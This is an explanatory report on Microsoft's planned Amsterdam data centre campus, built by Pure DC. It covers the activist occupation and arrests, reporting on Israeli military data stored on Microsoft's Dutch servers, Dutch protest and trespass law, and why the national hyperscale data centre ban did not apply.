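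ServerNews also reports that activists threw balloons of acid and paint at the site in June, and that Pure DC said this did not affect construction. The occupation that month was a separate action, which Monterie (2026), in *Bouw Amsterdams Microsoft-datacenter verstoord*, dates to Friday 12 June and attributes to Geef Tegengas. The same group therefore went onto the site at least twice in five months.

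### The case for the campus

The argument for building in Amsterdam begins with the city's shortage of data centre capacity. In the announcement, Pure DC's chief executive, Dawn Childs, called Amsterdam one of Europe's most constrained markets and said that the company had unlocked "new low-latency, high-quality capacity". Low latency means a short delay between a request and the response, which matters for video calls, payments and software that people use live, but much less for storing archives or training an AI model. The value of the location therefore depends on what Microsoft runs there.

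Microsoft took all 78 MW before work on the data halls began, so there is clearly demand from at least one customer. The market research firm Research & Markets, cited by ITPro, expects the Dutch data centre market to grow from $1.23 billion in 2024 to $3.39 billion in 2030. The accountancy firm PwC, cited by Corder and Naishadham, projects $5.6 trillion of capital spending on European data centres between 2026 and 2050. These are forecasts of what companies will spend, so they don't show that the public needs what the companies build. Technology expert Danny Mekic told EenVandaag that AI is booming and needs computing power, but also that the companies are pushing it on people.

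Pure DC's claims about the campus itself are a mixture of things that have already happened and promises:

| Pure DC's claim | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The campus is fully leased | Fact | Microsoft confirmed that it is the tenant |
| Permits are in place | Fact | Ministers told parliament that the building permit dates from 2020 |
| The substation is live, with 100 MVA secured | Fact, partly confirmed | The minister reported a 99 MW connection; Pure DC is the source for the substation being live |
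| Investment of more than €1 billion | Forecast | Pure DC's own figure |
| More than 1,000 jobs during development | Forecast | Pure DC's own figure, with no breakdown |
| About 80 permanent jobs | Forecast | Countable once the campus is running |
| PUE of 1.2 | Target | Measurable once the campus is running |

Pure DC has permits and a live substation, so it can start building now while other developers wait for years. That advantage doesn't show that giving the project the electricity was a good decision.

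The 1,000 jobs are hard to assess without knowing how long each one lasts. An electrician who works on the site for three months and one who stays for three years could each count as one job. The 80 permanent jobs are for engineers, maintenance workers, security guards and administrative staff. With €1 billion invested, that is one permanent job for every €12.5 million, not including the cost of servers. A low number is expected because data centres house machines, but it makes employment a weak reason to give one scarce land and power.

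Pure DC also promises to use local companies wherever possible, and to offer training and career guidance with local schools and universities. It has not said how much it expects to spend locally. Monterie reports that Google announced a further €5 billion of investment in Wallonia, Belgium, of which the environmental federation Canopea estimates only €200 million, or 4 per cent, will stay in the region. Canopea criticises such projects, and Amsterdam may have more suitable suppliers, but the estimate shows why the size of an investment is a poor guide to local benefit.

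**Efficiency.** Pure DC's project page describes a PUE of 1.2 as the Dutch energy efficiency target, so by the company's own account the campus would meet the expected standard but not beat it. The result will also depend on how heavily the servers are used, because some of the cooling and electrical equipment runs regardless of their workload. PUE measures only the overhead, so a data centre with an excellent PUE can still use a large share of a city's electricity.

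Pure DC's least convincing claim is that the campus will play a pivotal role in the region's "energy resilience". The company does not explain how, and based on the published facts, the project adds a large customer to the public grid but no new supply.

The Dutch Data Center Association told EenVandaag that data centres play a crucial role in daily life, citing payments, healthcare, education and working from home. That is true of data centres as a whole, but it is not evidence that any of these services depends on the Westpoort campus. Nobody has said which of them, if any, Microsoft would run there.

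In a report on the state of the sector, summarised by Monterie, the association made the more useful suggestion that permit decisions should take more account of the type of data centre and its customers. Such a rule could favour buildings that serve hospitals and banks. It would also have required asking who would use the Amsterdam project, which got its permit in 2020 without a known tenant.

Nathan Timmer of Geef Tegengas told EenVandaag that the campus would make a lot of money for Big Tech while ordinary people hardly benefited. Mekic gave some support to this view, saying that data centres pay tens of times less than a Dutch household for the electricity they take from the grid. EenVandaag does not show how he arrived at this, so the exact ratio is uncertain. But if large users do pay far less per unit, cloud services are cheap partly because of how the Netherlands sets its electricity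 charges.

Microsoft's recycling partly answers another complaint, about the mining of metals for electronics. In its fact sheet on its Dutch data centres, Microsoft (2025) reported that it reused or recycled 90.9 per cent of its end-of-life equipment worldwide in 2024, just above its target of 90 per cent. A centre in Amsterdam that processes old servers contributed to that figure. Recycling reduces the need for new metal but does not remove it, particularly for a company that is adding servers faster than it retires them.

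### What journalists found on the Dutch servers

The accusation that Microsoft's Dutch servers support Israeli military operations is far more serious, and Microsoft has confirmed part of it. It goes back to a joint investigation that the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published on 6 August 2025. The investigation concerned Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cites interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, and internal Microsoft documents leaked to the Guardian.

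According to the investigation, Yossi Sariel, who then led Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won support for a separate area for the unit within Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Until then, the unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects on its own servers. With Azure, it could keep the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank, and officers could listen to old calls by people who had not been suspects when they made them. Several sources described the ambition as storing "a million calls an hour".

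The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, with smaller amounts stored in Ireland and Israel. According to +972 Magazine, the documents do not show how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200. Dozens of Israeli army units had bought cloud services from Microsoft.

The other widely quoted figure, 200 million hours of audio, gives a sense of scale but is not a count of recordings. It is how much audio 11,500 terabytes would hold at about 128 kilobits per second, a common setting for music files. Standard digital telephone audio uses half that rate, so the same space could hold twice as many hours of calls. If much of the data was not audio, the number of hours would be far lower.

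Three Israeli intelligence sources told the journalists that the unit had used the stored calls to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, and that the calls often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, it found an excuse in the database. Others said the system had saved Israeli lives by picking up people who were planning attacks.

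Israeli officials had worried that if the data was kept abroad, a foreign court might restrict the service or make a cloud company hand over data. In a 2022 legal opinion, the Justice Ministry noted that France and Germany required companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations, and warned that the Netherlands was working on a similar law.

Microsoft and the army disputed the investigation when it appeared. Microsoft said its work with Unit 8200 was about cybersecurity, that it had never been aware of the surveillance of civilians, and that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. The army said it operated under international law, and later denied that Microsoft had ever helped it store or process data. Microsoft's own findings seven weeks later made the army's denial very hard to believe.

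On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. DutchNews.nl's *Israel used Microsoft’s Dutch data centre for mass surveillance* (2025) reported that he had admitted the army's use of the Middenmeer data centre, but his letter does not mention Middenmeer or say which building held the data. Middenmeer is a plausible guess because Microsoft's main Dutch site is there, but Microsoft also leases space near Schiphol.

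Some parts of the accusation are therefore better supported than others. It is established that Israel's defence ministry used data storage in the Netherlands. The data very likely included a huge number of intercepted calls, because the leaked documents and several sources agree and Microsoft found enough to cut off a customer. The link to airstrikes depends on anonymous officers who were in a position to know, but outsiders cannot check their accounts. They described officers using stored calls to choose and prepare targets, not targeting software running on Dutch servers.

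The claim about ICE is much weaker. Monterie reports it as an accusation that Geef Tegengas made on Instagram, and gives no evidence for it. The 2025 investigation and Microsoft's review were both about Israel, so neither supports it. Even if ICE stores data with Microsoft, that would not mean any of it is in the Netherlands, and an American agency has no obvious reason to keep its files in Amsterdam. The claim would be an objection to Microsoft as a company more than to its Dutch data centres.

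### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft (2025) gave its first answer in May, before the Unit 8200 story came out. After an internal review and further work by an outside firm, it said it had "no evidence to date" that the Israeli military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents.

On 15 August, nine days after the investigation appeared, Microsoft announced a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to carry it out. The investigators used Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails. They did not open the Israeli ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers not to look at their content. Smith acknowledged this limit when he thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

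The September decision disabled specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, for one unit of the ministry. Microsoft did not cut off the Israeli military, and Smith said the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. Microsoft declined to tell the Associated Press whether the customer was Unit 8200, or what would stop the army from moving the surveillance to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, according to an AP report carried by SecurityWeek. An Israeli security official told the AP that the decision would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army.

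The data had probably been moved by then. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025) quotes Microsoft as saying that the customer chose to transfer its data in August, a month before the services were cut. Sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move it to Amazon's cloud, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). The activists who climbed onto the roof at Middenmeer that August to demand the data's removal therefore got something close to what they asked for, but there is no sign that anyone deleted it.

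The timing led to a legal complaint in December 2025, when the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and the campaign group Ekō asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate Microsoft under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. According to the Irish Examiner, they alleged that Microsoft had "facilitated the removal of these data from EU servers" in a way that frustrated any investigation. Microsoft replied that customers own their data and that the transfer had not impeded its own review. That does not fully answer the complaint, which was about what a regulator could still examine. The regulator said it was assessing the case.

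The Dutch member of parliament Christine Teunissen had asked in August how the government could prevent data stored in the Netherlands from "being used to commit genocide". Caspar Veldkamp, then foreign minister, said he did not know what was on the servers but would ask for more information. He also said prosecutors could act if there were serious indications of crimes, according to Arab News.

In May 2026, Microsoft said that Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli business, would leave. The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, linked his departure to an investigation into whether the subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters about the defence ministry's use of its systems. Several managers responsible for governance reportedly left too, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the Israeli office. The published reports do not establish what Haimovich personally knew.

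Microsoft declared the inquiry finished on 4 June. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, reported for the Guardian that the investigators had looked at whether staff in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the army. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were still reservists. Microsoft's published five-page *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* does not mention the departures or divided loyalties. Microsoft wrote that the September findings had not changed. It neither repeated nor withdrew its earlier statement that it had no evidence of harm to people in Gaza.

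The company promised five changes:

- stricter checks before it signs contracts related to national security
- a review of how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments
- periodic reviews of its policies on acceptable use and national security when circumstances change, for example in a conflict
- clearer guidance for staff on what customers may and may not do
- a channel, called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report concerns anonymously

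The second of these seems closest to what went wrong. An employee with an Israeli clearance may know things about a customer that they are not allowed to tell headquarters. The reporting channel could also help, since people inside Microsoft were among the journalists' sources.

None of the five changes would let Microsoft look at what a customer stores, and for good reason. A hospital or city government that rents space on Azure does not want Microsoft reading its files, and many Dutch critics of American cloud companies fear that it could. The same promise of privacy made it hard for Microsoft to find out that a military customer was storing intercepted calls. Better checks on contracts and unusual use can reduce this problem, but Microsoft will probably still depend on employees and journalists to learn about the worst cases.

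Microsoft still supplies the Israeli defence ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including translation. No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign group led by Microsoft workers, rejects the company's investigation for that reason. *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft ‘sham’ investigation* (HG, 2026), published in The Canary, reports that the group called the summary an attempt to "whitewash" Microsoft's role. In December 2025, shareholders voted down a proposal that Microsoft should assess how well its human rights checks work, according to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy*.

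Microsoft's business with the ministry may be shrinking for other reasons. Globes reported in May that the ministry wanted a smaller contract when it renewed at the end of 2026, and that its technology units had already moved much of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google. Those two companies agreed to build data centres in Israel, partly to keep government data out of reach of foreign regulators. Microsoft would mostly supply simpler products such as desktop software.

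### What will run on the campus

Almost nothing is known about the work planned for the three towers. Microsoft has confirmed that it is the tenant but has not named any customers or services. Pure DC says only that the data halls will support "high density compute", meaning that each server rack will draw many kilowatts. AI chips need halls like that, which suggests that Microsoft at least wants the option of running AI there. But such halls can also hold ordinary servers, and Pure DC has said that the building will suit both. Some news reports call the site an "AI data centre", which is more than either company has said.

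Microsoft itself may not have a fixed answer about what the towers will be used for. Customers of a large cloud platform usually choose a region, such as the western Netherlands, and the provider spreads their files and programs over its buildings there. If Microsoft adds the campus to its existing Dutch region, the towers will probably hold a changing mixture of those customers' work, which could include both hospital records and worthless AI images. Microsoft also replaces servers every few years, so the work done there in 2035 may have little to do with the work done in 2028.

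Timmer's prediction that the campus will serve only worthless or harmful purposes is therefore very unlikely to be true. The fear that some military customer might use part of it is more reasonable, because Microsoft rents cloud services to armed forces, and one of them used its Dutch servers for years before the company acted. The Israeli unit at the centre of the scandal is unlikely to be that customer, though, because Microsoft has disabled its services and its data has reportedly been moved elsewhere.

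So far Microsoft has not said whether the campus will join the existing Dutch region, how much of it is for AI, or whether the company will accept military work there. Microsoft could reduce the uncertainty by answering these questions, without naming any customers. The site will have no servers until the first phase is finished, which Pure DC expects in 2028.

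## The mayor's prohibition, the arrests and the legal aftermath

ANP reported that Halsema had prohibited the action and that there was a designated place to protest. Both can be true, because Dutch mayors often forbid one form of protest and allow another on the same day.

### What Halsema probably banned

The exact terms of Halsema's order are uncertain, because news reports do not quote it and its text was not readily available online as of 5 December 2026. However, what the police allowed on the street gives a fairly good idea of the terms.

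A separate support demonstration was held on the Plimsollweg at 12:00. *Supportdemo Stop Nieuwe Datacenters*, a notice on the Dutch protest-listing website Wat kan ik doen?, advertised a "teach-in" there by University of Amsterdam lecturers on data centres, democracy and AI, and openly supported Geef Tegengas's action. Joop reported that the demonstration was right beside the building site, and none of the reports from the day describes police clearing it. Halsema is therefore very unlikely to have banned all protest on the street.

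The police account also suggests that officers were willing to let people demonstrate even though they suspected them of planning a break-in. According to the German news agency dpa, relayed by InternetUA's *У Нідерландах затримали до 200 учасників протесту проти будівництва дата-центру Microsoft* (2026), officers told the group with the tools to leave them behind, after which it could go on to the designated protest area.

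Halsema may have banned only the occupation, or she may have banned Geef Tegengas's whole action and offered the designated place as an alternative. The difference matters most for the roughly thirty activists whom riot police held back outside the fence. Under the broader ban, they could have committed an offence just by taking part in the action on a public road.

Rotterdam dealt with the same group four months earlier, and the city's order is public. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Wom besluit* (2026), signed on 25 June by the deputy mayor, Tim Versnel, concerned two days of protest in the port by climate groups including Geef Tegengas. The group had notified the city of a stationary demonstration for up to 1,000 people on 26 June, from 14:00 to 21:00. Officials discussed it with the organisers and agreed to accommodate it.

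Nobody had notified the city of the 27 June action, for which officials expected 700 to 1,000 people. Geef Tegengas would not clarify the plans when officials asked. Versnel prohibited the action at gas terminals, on the premises of petrochemical and industrial companies, at places with gas pipes or access to underground pipelines, on the railway and on a list of named waterways. He also banned carrying objects clearly meant for a long stay or a blockade. He did not ban protest throughout the port that day, and the city's offer to find another location for the protest remained open.

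A similar order in Amsterdam would explain both of ANP's reports and the demand that demonstrators hand over an angle grinder and climbing gear. But not all of Versnel's reasons apply to the Amsterdam case. He cited hazardous substances, the size of the port and the extreme heat forecast for that day. The Plimsollweg site has other dangers, including scaffolding, a crane and a live substation, and activists had already occupied it in June. These would be obvious reasons for Halsema to give, but it is not known which she gave.

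An earlier letter from Halsema (2024) to the organiser of another protest gives some idea of how she words such decisions. She attached a map of the demonstration location and warned that breaking a condition was an offence and a ground for ending the protest. She wrote that the authorities would act "immediately and visibly" if participants committed crimes or if there was a threat of disorder. She expected the organiser to tell all participants what the limits were.

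### When a mayor may ban a demonstration

Demonstrators in the Netherlands do not need a permit. Article 9 of the constitution, the Public Assemblies Act (*Wet openbare manifestaties*, or Wom) and the European Convention on Human Rights protect their right to protest, as Gemeente Haarlemmermeer (2024) explained in its own policy rules on demonstrations. The Wom gives the mayor powers over protests in public places, which work roughly as follows:

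1. Organisers notify the municipality in advance, under rules that the local council sets.
2. The mayor may then impose conditions, such as a time or a place, but only to protect health, to keep traffic moving or to prevent disorder.
3. The mayor may ban the protest if one of those interests requires it, or if the organisers gave notice late, incompletely or not at all.
4. During the protest, the mayor may give directions, which the police usually pass on.
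5. The mayor may order people to disperse if they ignore a ban, a condition or a direction, or if one of the three interests requires it.

The mayor may not act against a protest at any stage because of its message. Halsema, for example, could not have banned the action for accusing Microsoft of helping the Israeli army. A missing notification is also a weak reason on its own, because the European Court of Human Rights expects authorities to show some tolerance towards a peaceful protest even when organisers have not followed the formalities.

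A fenced building site is not a public place under the Wom. In places that are not public, Article 8 gives the mayor a narrower power to end gatherings, which Gemeente Rotterdam cited alongside the ordinary powers. Cutting through a fence onto someone else's land was already a crime, so the occupation was illegal without Halsema using any of these powers. The ban mattered more on the road outside, where it gave the police a clearer basis for stopping people before they reached the fence and directing them to the place where they could protest.

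Mayors can also issue an emergency ordinance under the Municipalities Act, a heavier measure that can restrict everyone in an area, but Amsterdam regards this as exceptional. In undated speaking notes about a study by Amnesty International, Gemeente Amsterdam called the Wom the proper framework for regulating demonstrations in ordinary cases. The city also agreed with Amnesty that authorities sometimes use disorder as an argument for restricting protest when existing law is enough to deal with the disorder. Halsema therefore probably used the Wom on 6 November, but ANP did not report the legal basis.

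People who disagree with such an order have six weeks to object. That process is too slow for a protest planned for the same week, so they can also ask a judge to suspend the order urgently. In a case described in ELSC's *Legal Victory*, a judge overruled Amsterdam's ban on a protest outside the Concertgebouw, the city's main concert hall. ELSC, which gives legal help to pro-Palestinian campaigners, supported the protesters. The city had offered them the Museumplein, a square across a busy road, but they argued that moving there would make the protest pointless.

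Courts take seriously protesters' strong interest in being near the people or company they are criticising, but the Concertgebouw case would probably not have helped Geef Tegengas much. If the designated place was where the support demonstration stood, people there could shout to the occupiers through the fence, so a judge would have had little reason to find that the location hid the protest from its target.

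### The dispute over police force

The police cited the tools, the forced entry, the damage and the refusal to leave. These are good reasons for stopping people and clearing the site, but not necessarily for using batons and pepper spray at the fence.

Councillor Anke Bakker was the most prominent critic. She planned to consult Amnesty's observers and then question Halsema. Het Parool, whose live blog Joop quoted, also wrote in its headline that the ME was intervening "hard".

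In the statement published by Nieuws.nl, the police did not fully answer this criticism. They explained only the confrontation over the tools on the way to the site, not why officers later used batons and pepper spray at the fence.

Article 7 of the Dutch Police Act allows officers to use force only for a lawful purpose that justifies it, and only if they cannot achieve that purpose in another way. The force must be reasonable and moderate, and officers must give a warning first if they can. They must also report any use of force to a superior, so the police should have internal records of what happened at the fence.

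Stopping people from reaching a crane and scaffolding was clearly a lawful purpose. It is harder to judge whether the force was moderate. A baton used to push back someone climbing a fence is easier to justify than a blow to someone standing still or retreating. The published accounts lack this detail. Video footage, medical records and the observers' notes would be much better evidence than the police summary or Bakker's second-hand stories.

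In *Oya Ataman v. Turkey* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 11 after police used pepper spray to break up a small, peaceful demonstration in Istanbul. The organisers had not given the required notice, but the court thought the police had been too impatient. Amsterdam's police have a stronger case, because people were breaking into a building site and officers waited hours before clearing the occupation, but that patience doesn't justify every blow at the fence.

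The police work under the mayor when they keep public order and under the public prosecution service (*Openbaar Ministerie*, or OM) when they investigate crimes. The council can therefore question Halsema about the ban, the clearance and the force used to keep people out, but she does not decide whether anyone is prosecuted. Anyone who was hit or sprayed can file a complaint with the police and then go to the National Ombudsman.

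### From 150 to 218 arrests

The number of arrests rose after Friday evening because the first figure, 150 to 200, was only a police estimate. At that point, the police suspected those arrested of *huisvredebreuk*, or trespass. They planned to question all of them, according to the financial news service dpa-AFX in *Protest gegen Microsoft-Rechenzentrum in Amsterdam* (onvista, 2026). The police linked the suspected stolen items to some of these people and the damage to others, which suggests that they already suspected certain people of more than trespass, although they did not say how many.

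Nieuws.nl's *Alle 218 demonstranten bij datacentrum weer vrij* (2026) put the number of detained demonstrators at 218 and reported that all were free by 15:48 on Saturday. One person had spent the night in a police cell, for reasons ANP did not explain, and went home during the day.

The one person who stayed overnight may have been suspected of a more serious offence, refused to give a name or reached the cells late. Under the ordinary custody rules, police can hold a suspect for questioning for six hours for basic trespass, or nine hours for vandalism and other offences for which a judge could order pre-trial detention. The hours between midnight and nine in the morning do not count. Police can also keep someone longer to establish the person's identity.

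ANP also reported on Saturday that "the data centre" was filing an *aangifte*, a formal report to the police, for trespass, vandalism and burglary. It did not name the company, which was most likely Pure DC, because Microsoft is only the future tenant.

### Trespass, vandalism and burglary

Article 138 of the Dutch Criminal Code prohibits trespass in homes, enclosed rooms and enclosed grounds that someone else is using. A person commits trespass by entering unlawfully, or by being there unlawfully and failing to leave at once when the rightful user, or someone acting for that user, tells them to.

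The site counts as enclosed because it was fenced, and Pure DC and its builders were using it, even if nobody was working there that Friday. The law treats anyone who breaks or climbs in as having entered unlawfully, which covers the people who used the ladders or cut the fence. Someone who walked through a hole that others had cut would have a slightly different argument, but the fence had made it obvious that the public was not welcome.

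The case against most of the occupiers therefore does not depend on whether they ignored the police's megaphone announcements. They had probably committed the offence when they entered, and leaving voluntarily did not undo it. Those who left before the arrests avoided custody mainly because the police let them go.

The maximum sentence for trespass is one year in prison or a fine of more than €10,000. A court can increase the prison term by a third, to 16 months, when two or more people commit the offence together. These maximums are for the worst cases, and Dutch judges rarely impose sentences close to them on a protester who has caused no harm.

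| Offence | Maximum custody | What prosecutors would have to prove | What reports describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking an order under the Wom | 2 months | The person knew of or should have followed a valid order, and broke it | A ban by the mayor, with terms that are not public |
| Trespass | 1 year, or 16 months for a group | The person unlawfully entered or stayed on enclosed grounds | A cut fence, ladders and arrests on the site |
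| Vandalism | 2 years | The person deliberately damaged someone else's property | A hole in the fence and graffiti; police alleged further damage |
| Theft after breaking in | 6 years | The person took something, intending to keep it, after entry by breaking or climbing | Items that police think came from the site |

Breaking a Wom order is a minor offence, while the other three are crimes. The police therefore announced the arrests on a more serious suspicion than enforcing Halsema's ban required.

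Dutch law has no separate offence of burglary (*inbraak*), the most serious-sounding accusation in the company's report. The equivalent crime is theft by a person who broke in or climbed in. If activists cut the fence but took nothing, that is trespass and vandalism. The accusation therefore depends on the suspected stolen items and what they were. Someone who put on a builder's helmet while sitting on the scaffolding may not have meant to keep it, but someone who packed power tools into a bag would find that hard to claim.

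Vandalism is also difficult to prove against a whole crowd, because prosecutors would normally need to link a particular person to specific damage, such as the fence or the spray paint. Public violence by a group is a separate offence that covers damage to property as well as attacks on people. It requires only a significant contribution to what the group did, but standing nearby would not be enough. Prosecutors choose the charges and do not have to follow the list in the company's report.

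### What a human rights defence could achieve

Occupiers who end up in court are likely to rely on Article 11 of the European Convention, which protects peaceful assembly. A judge would first ask whether the assembly was peaceful. Violence by a few people does not remove protection from everyone else, and an illegal protest can still count as peaceful. In *Laurijsen and Others v. the Netherlands* (2023), the European court found that Dutch judges had wrongly denied Article 11 protection to people convicted after a protest against the eviction of an Amsterdam squat.

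Article 11 does not generally give people a right to protest on private land. In *Appleby v. the United Kingdom* (2003), the court rejected a claim by campaigners after a shopping centre's owner stopped them from collecting signatures inside, because they could still reach the public elsewhere. The court left room for an exception where the owner's refusal makes any effective protest impossible. The occupiers in Amsterdam could hardly claim this, since others were demonstrating right next to the site.

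The convention gives the protesters stronger protection against harsh punishment. In *Taranenko v. Russia* (2014), protesters had pushed past guards into a government building in Moscow, locked themselves in an office and damaged furniture. The court accepted that police could arrest and remove them. But it found that a year in pre-trial detention, followed by a suspended three-year prison sentence, was far too harsh for the protester who brought the case.

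On this reasoning, Amsterdam was entitled to end the occupation, and a court could convict people for taking part. A long prison sentence would be very hard to justify for someone who entered the site, sat on the scaffolding and hurt nobody. Dutch judges can also find a person guilty and impose no penalty.

Geef Tegengas's argument that society must act when institutions fail might persuade a judge to be lenient. It is less likely to win an acquittal on grounds of necessity, which usually requires an immediate danger and no reasonable lawful alternative. The towers had no servers yet, and the group had a place to protest next to them.

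### What prosecutors can do next

Release only means that the police no longer needed to hold these people, or no longer could. All 218 may still be suspects. The OM can choose between several outcomes for each of them:

- **Dismissal**, either because the evidence is too weak or because prosecution would not serve the public interest. Prosecutors can attach conditions, such as staying out of trouble for a set period.
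- **A penalty order**, in which the prosecutor imposes a fine or up to 180 hours of community service without a trial. The suspect can object, usually within 14 days, and have a judge hear the case.
- **A summons** to appear in court, where only a judge can impose a prison sentence.

As of 5 December 2026, four weeks after the arrests, the OM does not appear to have announced any prosecution over the occupation. The limitation period for basic trespass is six years, so prosecutors could bring those cases until November 2032.

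A case from the same summer suggests that mass arrests often end without prosecution. Police had said they would take a tougher line on motorway blockades, and on 29 August they arrested 53 people when Extinction Rebellion blocked the A12 in The Hague despite a ban on the demonstration. According to Nieuws.nl's *OM vervolgt meeste XR’ers na A12-blokkade niet* (2026), the Public Prosecution Service (OM) decided not to prosecute the 51 who were suspected only of breaking the Public Assemblies Act (Wom).

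The OM said it does not prosecute a first Wom offence, gives a warning for the next one and prosecutes only people who repeatedly and knowingly break the Act. It still had to deal with the cases of the other two people in The Hague, who police believed had caused the blockade by deliberately stopping traffic.

The Amsterdam protesters cannot assume they will be treated the same way, because the police arrested them for trespass, which is a crime and not covered by that Wom policy. But prosecutors will probably divide them as they did the A12 group, where they dropped the cases of people who had only taken part and kept those of two people accused of specific acts. In Amsterdam, they would concentrate on anyone linked to the cut fence, the damage or the suspected stolen items.

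The clearance of a pro-Palestinian camp at the University of Amsterdam in May 2024 had a more similar setting, since protesters there also refused to leave someone else's premises. Cursor's *Police break up tent camp at University of Amsterdam; 125 protesters arrested* reports that Halsema talked to them in the evening but could not persuade them to leave. Police broke through the barricades with a digger at about 3:00 and arrested some 125 people. Most put up little or no resistance, but some people threw stones and set off fireworks, and one officer suffered hearing damage.

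Nearly all of those protesters were soon released, but four stayed in custody. The quick release of the 218 people in November was therefore not unusual for Amsterdam, and neither side should read it as a judgment on the occupation. Cursor did not report how the university cases ended, so they show how police handle mass arrests, but not how those arrested are sentenced.

People who entered the site and did nothing else seem most likely to receive dismissals, warnings or modest penalties. Repeat offenders face a greater risk, and Geef Tegengas had occupied the same site in June. Prosecutors may also bring at least some cases to court to discourage a third break-in.

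Pure DC can influence whether anyone is prosecuted but does not make the decision. If prosecutors drop a case, a company that suffered directly from the offence can ask the court of appeal to order a prosecution. It can also claim its losses as an injured party in a criminal trial, or sue separately in a civil court. Dutch civil law can make members of a group jointly liable for damage if the risk of it should have kept them from joining in. An individual activist could therefore owe more in compensation than in a fine for trespass, depending on the cost of the damage, for which ANP gave no figure. ANP's report on the *aangifte* mentions no claim for compensation.

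## Whether the project got round the ban on hyperscale data centres

The national ban on hyperscale data centres did not apply to Microsoft's Amsterdam campus, because the campus covers too little ground and got its building permit 15 months before the ban existed. In a January 2026 headline, NRC announced that Amsterdam was getting a hyperscale for Microsoft despite the ban. Critics have argued ever since that someone split one campus into three on paper to escape it. The split is real, but it did not determine whether the ban applied.

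### The national rule

The ban began on 16 February 2022, when Hugo de Jonge, then housing minister, issued a temporary "preparatory decision" to hold up new projects while the government wrote permanent rules. The decision, published in the government gazette, the Staatscourant (2022), lasted nine months, so the government renewed it twice before the permanent rule took effect on 1 January 2024.

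The Staatsblad's *Besluit van 20 december 2023, houdende wijziging van Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (2023) forbids municipalities from allowing a hyperscale data centre in their land-use plans, except in two areas. These are the area around the Eemshaven, a port in the northern province of Groningen, and Agriport A7, a business area in the Wieringermeer polder, near Microsoft's data centres at Middenmeer.

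The regulation defines a hyperscale as a data centre with a built floor area of more than 10 hectares ("bebouwd vloeroppervlakte van meer dan 10 ha") and an electrical connection of 70 MW or more ("en een elektrisch aansluitvermogen van 70 MW of meer"). The explanatory note confirms that a project must meet both conditions, and leaves data centres that meet only one to provinces and municipalities.

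The note also explains where the numbers come from. At around 70 MW, a data centre usually needs a direct connection to the high-voltage grid, and a single-storey building with that much power covers about 10 hectares. The government knew that a taller building could fit more power onto less land. According to the Staatsblad, such multi-storey data centres fall outside the definition.

### One campus or three

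Each of the three towers has a 33 MW connection, well under the limit, but the campus has 99 MW in total. If power were the only condition, whether the ban applied would depend on whether the towers count as one data centre or three.

The towers would very probably count as a single hyperscale data centre. Under the explanatory note, a group of buildings counts as one if they stand in the same area and work together as a whole. The connection between them can be geographical, technical, functional or organisational. These towers share a plot, a developer, a substation and a tenant. The temporary ban already covered "integrated groups of buildings", according to an analysis by the law firm CMS cited by W.Media, so splitting the project would have been unlikely to avoid the ban even in 2022.

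But counting the towers together does not bring them under the ban, because of their area:

| How to count | Built area | Connection | Hyperscale under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tower | Less than 2.2 ha | 33 MW | No |
| All three, ground covered | 2.2 ha at most | 99 MW | No |
| All three, every floor | About 9.5 ha | 99 MW | No, but only just |
| The same power on one storey | About 14 ha | 99 MW | Yes |

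The third row matters because the regulation's wording refers to floor area, so someone could argue that all the floors count. The campus would then be under the 10-hectare limit by only about half a hectare. The minister used the 2.2-hectare figure instead, and the government's reasoning about single-storey and multi-storey buildings supports that choice.

The last row is an estimate that scales up the government's ratio of 10 hectares to 70 MW. Mona Keijzer told parliament that she did not know whether the campus would have exceeded 10 hectares if the developer had built it like data centres elsewhere in the country, but by that ratio it probably would have. The height of the towers, not their number, therefore kept the project outside the definition.

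The province of Noord-Holland gave a less convincing explanation. It first told provincial councillors that "these separate data centers do not meet the criteria for a hyperscale", according to Techzine's report on NRC's investigation. It later accepted that the project could be considered a single data centre, but pointed out that the first plans dated from 2016. The province's conclusion was right, but its first answer made the split sound like the deciding factor, which is probably one reason the accusation has lasted.

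### Amsterdam's own limits

News reports often confuse the national ban with Amsterdam's separate rules. Utrecht University's event page *Sustainability and the Dutch Data Centre Landscape* describes the project as circumventing "the city's ban on hyperscale data centres". The city's 2025 moratorium applies to new data centres and extensions in general, so dividing a large data centre into three would not have avoided it.

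The city first froze data centre development for one year on 12 July 2019, to allow time to write a policy. It later restricted data centres through its zoning plan, but made exceptions for some projects already under way. For example, it decided that the data centre company Global Switch could still get permission to expand, because the company had consulted the city and applied before the draft plan came out. The city made this decision in response to an objection, which also included a warning that the plan could lead to compensation claims.

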